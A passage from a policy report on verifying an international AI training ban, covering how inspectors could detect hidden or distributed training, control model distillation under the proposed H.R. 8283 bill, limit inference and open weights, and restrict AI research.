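Because the agreement lets companies run existing models, inspectors have to tell inference from training. With current methods, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run one. Inspectors could therefore require slow connections between groups of chips, which would make large training runs impractical. Connections within each group would have to stay fast, because a model too big for one chip needs them to run.

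Software can also classify the kind of computing a site is doing. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but only where operators cooperated. If 5 of 1,000 sites were hiding training, a classifier with that accuracy would probably find all 5, but it would also flag about 50 innocent sites. Its results could help inspectors decide where to look, but they wouldn't prove a violation.

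Power meters may be more useful than the earlier evidence suggested. Training repeats a cycle of steps, so a site's power use has a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can detect this rhythm when someone hides training in a declared inference workload. Over a long run, the method caught most of the hidden training within a day. The best attempt to hide training escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

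That extra computation is a strong deterrent for long runs. At the largest sites, however, detection within a day is too slow. Even with 93% more computation, a run at the MIRI ceiling would take 100,000 H100s less than six hours, so the model would exist before inspectors knew about it. Limits on connection speed matter more at these sites because they apply before a run starts.

The most precise measure would be a meter on each chip that counts operations and stops the chip at a licensed limit. H100s already contain performance counters, but Ansari considers these weak evidence against a dishonest owner because they were designed for debugging. One proposal would add 10,000 small security circuits to a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

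The meters would take up little space but need years to develop and deploy. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before enough chips have them, or 5.5 to 8 years in all. Scher and colleagues hope that, within one to two years of finishing a design, engineers could add meters to chips that are already tracked. Until then, the agreement would rely on inspectors at the site, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

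Ansari concludes that a treaty most needs the mechanisms that are least ready. He recommends hardware that reveals tampering, as a seal on a nuclear container does, because no hardware can resist every attack by a government. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), which uses measurements that operators already collect, argues that governments are more likely to adopt monitoring methods that preserve the privacy of law-abiding users.

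### Detecting training across many sites

Someone could also spread a training run over many small clusters, each below the size that inspectors monitor. The MIRI agreement already prohibits this, so the difficulty is detecting it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes extending the 16-chip limit to memory, so that owners would have to declare any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes. It estimates that this would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites.

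Using more sites means more purchases to hide and more technicians who might report them. Scher and colleagues would offer whistleblowers asylum and void any contract that forbids them to speak. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) favours a registry of chips, because distributed training is less efficient and so needs more hardware. It also suggests chips that report their location, since many stopping at once would alert the authorities. Both measures are less effective if many older chips are missing from the registry.

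Barnett suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters, though a lower limit would make inspections more likely to affect ordinary owners. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that a frontier-scale operation could stay secret, but MIRI bases this partly on a simulation that extends published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. A run just above the ceiling would need far fewer sites than a frontier-scale one.

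The draft agreement allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. Each inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently veto an inspection on its own territory. MIRI's later article describes random inspections by council members, which would require a different rule.

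### Controlling access to strong models

Distillation is hard to detect from outside a data centre because the student model's training run may be small. It is easier to detect at the teacher model, because someone has to collect its answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, lists four kinds of evidence: what a customer asks for, who owns the account, where the traffic comes from, and how the account behaves over time.

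A developer can see all four on its own service. When customers use the same model through a cloud company, that company sees the traffic and may have promised not to share it with the developer. Resellers can hide the customer's identity from both. Each company therefore sees only part of a large campaign.

American companies hesitate to combine their evidence because cooperation between competitors can break antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act limits what providers may disclose about customers. CNAS wants the government to state that companies may share technical warning signs. They could exchange hashes, or digital fingerprints, of suspicious requests, as technology companies already do with terrorist material. Matching hashes would reveal a campaign without exposing the text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has started to share information, but xAI was not a member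 in June.

There is some evidence that access controls work. The Business Times, citing one unnamed source, reports that Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved. On 23 November Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models about three to four times as large. If so, better methods made up for some of what the company lost.

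A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), aims to stop foreign adversaries from using distillation to extract key features of closed American models. It would order an assessment of such campaigns, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that it would cost about $35 million through 2031.

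In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass the bill. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) describes a newer, milder proposal for the federal standards agency, NIST, to advise companies on defences.

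In June, CNAS noted that the Commerce Department didn't treat access to a model as an export it controls, so adding a company to its Entity List might not stop American providers from serving that company. CNAS recommends an emergency order that would bar American providers from serving the Chinese developers and put full financial sanctions on resellers involved in documented distillation campaigns. If distillation continued, the developers would face full sanctions too.

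China rejects this approach. In July its commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). In September the ministry called distillation a common practice and accused Washington of double standards, because some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" but also offered talks. The MIRI agreement requires the two governments to run inspections together, so a sanctions dispute over distillation could damage the cooperation that a training ban depends on.

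Some critics worry that H.R. 8283 could harm research. 何 (2026) explains in the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* that the bill relies heavily on breaches of a provider's terms of service. Companies write those terms themselves and can change them at any time, so an ordinary research method could become grounds for federal sanctions. The critics would limit the law to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, require a public summary of the evidence for each listing, and protect open-source and safety research. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, also wants changes that protect legitimate research.

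The narrower definition would resolve most of the objection, but it would do little for a training ban because the bill protects American companies from foreign rivals rather than preventing general AI. A company could still distil its own models or buy permission to use someone else's, and anyone could use an open model as a teacher. A ban would need its own limits on how student models are trained.

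### Published weights

A published model is a file that runs without contacting its developer. Nobody has a list of the copies, and removing the file from a public library doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. This is why the MIRI agreement caps further training of these models instead of banning their use.

The cap can block heavy reinforcement learning on long tasks, but not small changes to a model. In a later study of inference controls, Ansari notes that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside a model, but controls on the platform that hosts it can survive. CNAS points out that large cloud companies sell access to open models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, so rules for those cloud companies would reach many users.

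MIRI's memory limit would help control the largest open models. Kimi K3 needs more than twice the memory that an undeclared cluster could have. Someone with a copy could store it anywhere but would have to run the whole model at a site that inspectors could visit. The limit wouldn't cover smaller open models. A ban could also forbid developers to publish stronger weights, which would keep the problem from growing.

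### Scaffolds and limits on inference

Inspectors can't search every computer for scaffold software, so they would have to look at finished systems and how people use them. Goemans and colleagues propose four kinds of governance beyond the model:

- System governance would ask companies whose products far outperform the underlying model to test them and add safeguards, as model developers do, provided that regulators could find them.
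- Entity governance would regulate the organisation, for example by requiring an internal review before it releases a scaffold with unexpected abilities. It works poorly for open models and scattered developers, and licences could favour established companies.
- Agent governance would give AI agents identities, limits on what they can access, and standard ways to communicate. This could help inspectors trace a network of agents that has no single owner.
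- Cloud governance would check customers' identities and look for dangerous requests or unusual amounts of inference.

Goemans and colleagues suggest that cloud providers combine the signals. A provider might inspect a customer's logs only if a classifier flagged dangerous content, the customer's inference use jumped at the same time, and there was no known legitimate reason. They warn that nobody has studied the legal, technical and commercial feasibility in depth, and that heavy use may soon be too common to stand out.

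Ansari's later study is more optimistic about the technology but less optimistic about enforcement. He examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and found that major providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. But none of the 20 was adequate against a capable government that runs the models itself, which is the case a treaty between rival governments has to deal with.

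A cap on the world's total inference would be a very poor way to provide the controls that the MIRI drafters expect to need once models can automate AI research. A cap low enough to stop automated researchers would first cut off almost everyone else. Suppose a billion people each receive 10,000 tokens a day from a model with 10¹¹ active parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, twice the MIRI ceiling for a training run. Ten thousand research agents writing 50 tokens a second around the clock would produce about 4.3 × 10¹⁰ tokens a day, or 0.4% of what the billion users receive.

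A limit per customer would be fairer. Ten million tokens a day is a thousand times the ordinary use in this example, and enough to run about two of those agents continuously. Most people would never notice the limit, but a software company that relies on hundreds of agents would need an exemption. Providers would also have to verify identities to stop customers from holding many accounts. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy much more than monitoring training runs does. If governments also checked what people asked, every user would lose privacy, including those who use AI for medical or legal questions.

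### Restricting research

A research ban could cover better training methods and scaffolds before anyone used them, without requiring governments to monitor everyone who uses AI. Under the MIRI agreement, each country would have an agency that stays in contact with researchers working near the restricted topics and punishes violations. The United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations that used to do AI research.

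The drafters think this is feasible because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that there are 5,000 at the top companies, based on the 2,708 contributors in the published lists for six leading models or model families, plus an allowance for companies that publish no list. They believe only hundreds are critical. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget.

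Those figures count people who can build a frontier model with today's methods. A training ban would make that skill matter less and cheap experiments matter more. The drafters estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that Hugging Face had 8 million users in 2025. They concede that a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, and that intelligence agencies could easily miss such a project.

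Nuclear secrecy is their main precedent, but a bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, so a leaked design isn't enough to make one, whereas a leaked training method works on chips that people already own. Cryptography is a closer comparison. The United States treated encryption as a military export until 1996, but encryption software still spread around the world. Other precedents relied less on punishment. In 1975 biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA, and from 1994 an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

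The free-inquiry objection is that governments would punish people for teaching and publishing ideas, most of which have harmless uses. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think limits on computation alone would fail. They expect most researchers to obey the law, so ending funding and publication would achieve much of the ban's aim. They also promise a narrow ban, but as worded in their notes it would cover a large part of the field.

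Critics also fear that tracking researchers and concentrating chips would help authoritarian governments. The drafters reply that the present course is worse, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, could gain unrivalled power. To limit abuse of the ban, the drafters propose shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency. Their reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a ban. Someone who doubts that would see the ban as decades of surveillance to guard against a remote danger.

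The draft also lets a researcher's own government oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. That could protect researchers from foreign investigators, but not from a repressive government at home.
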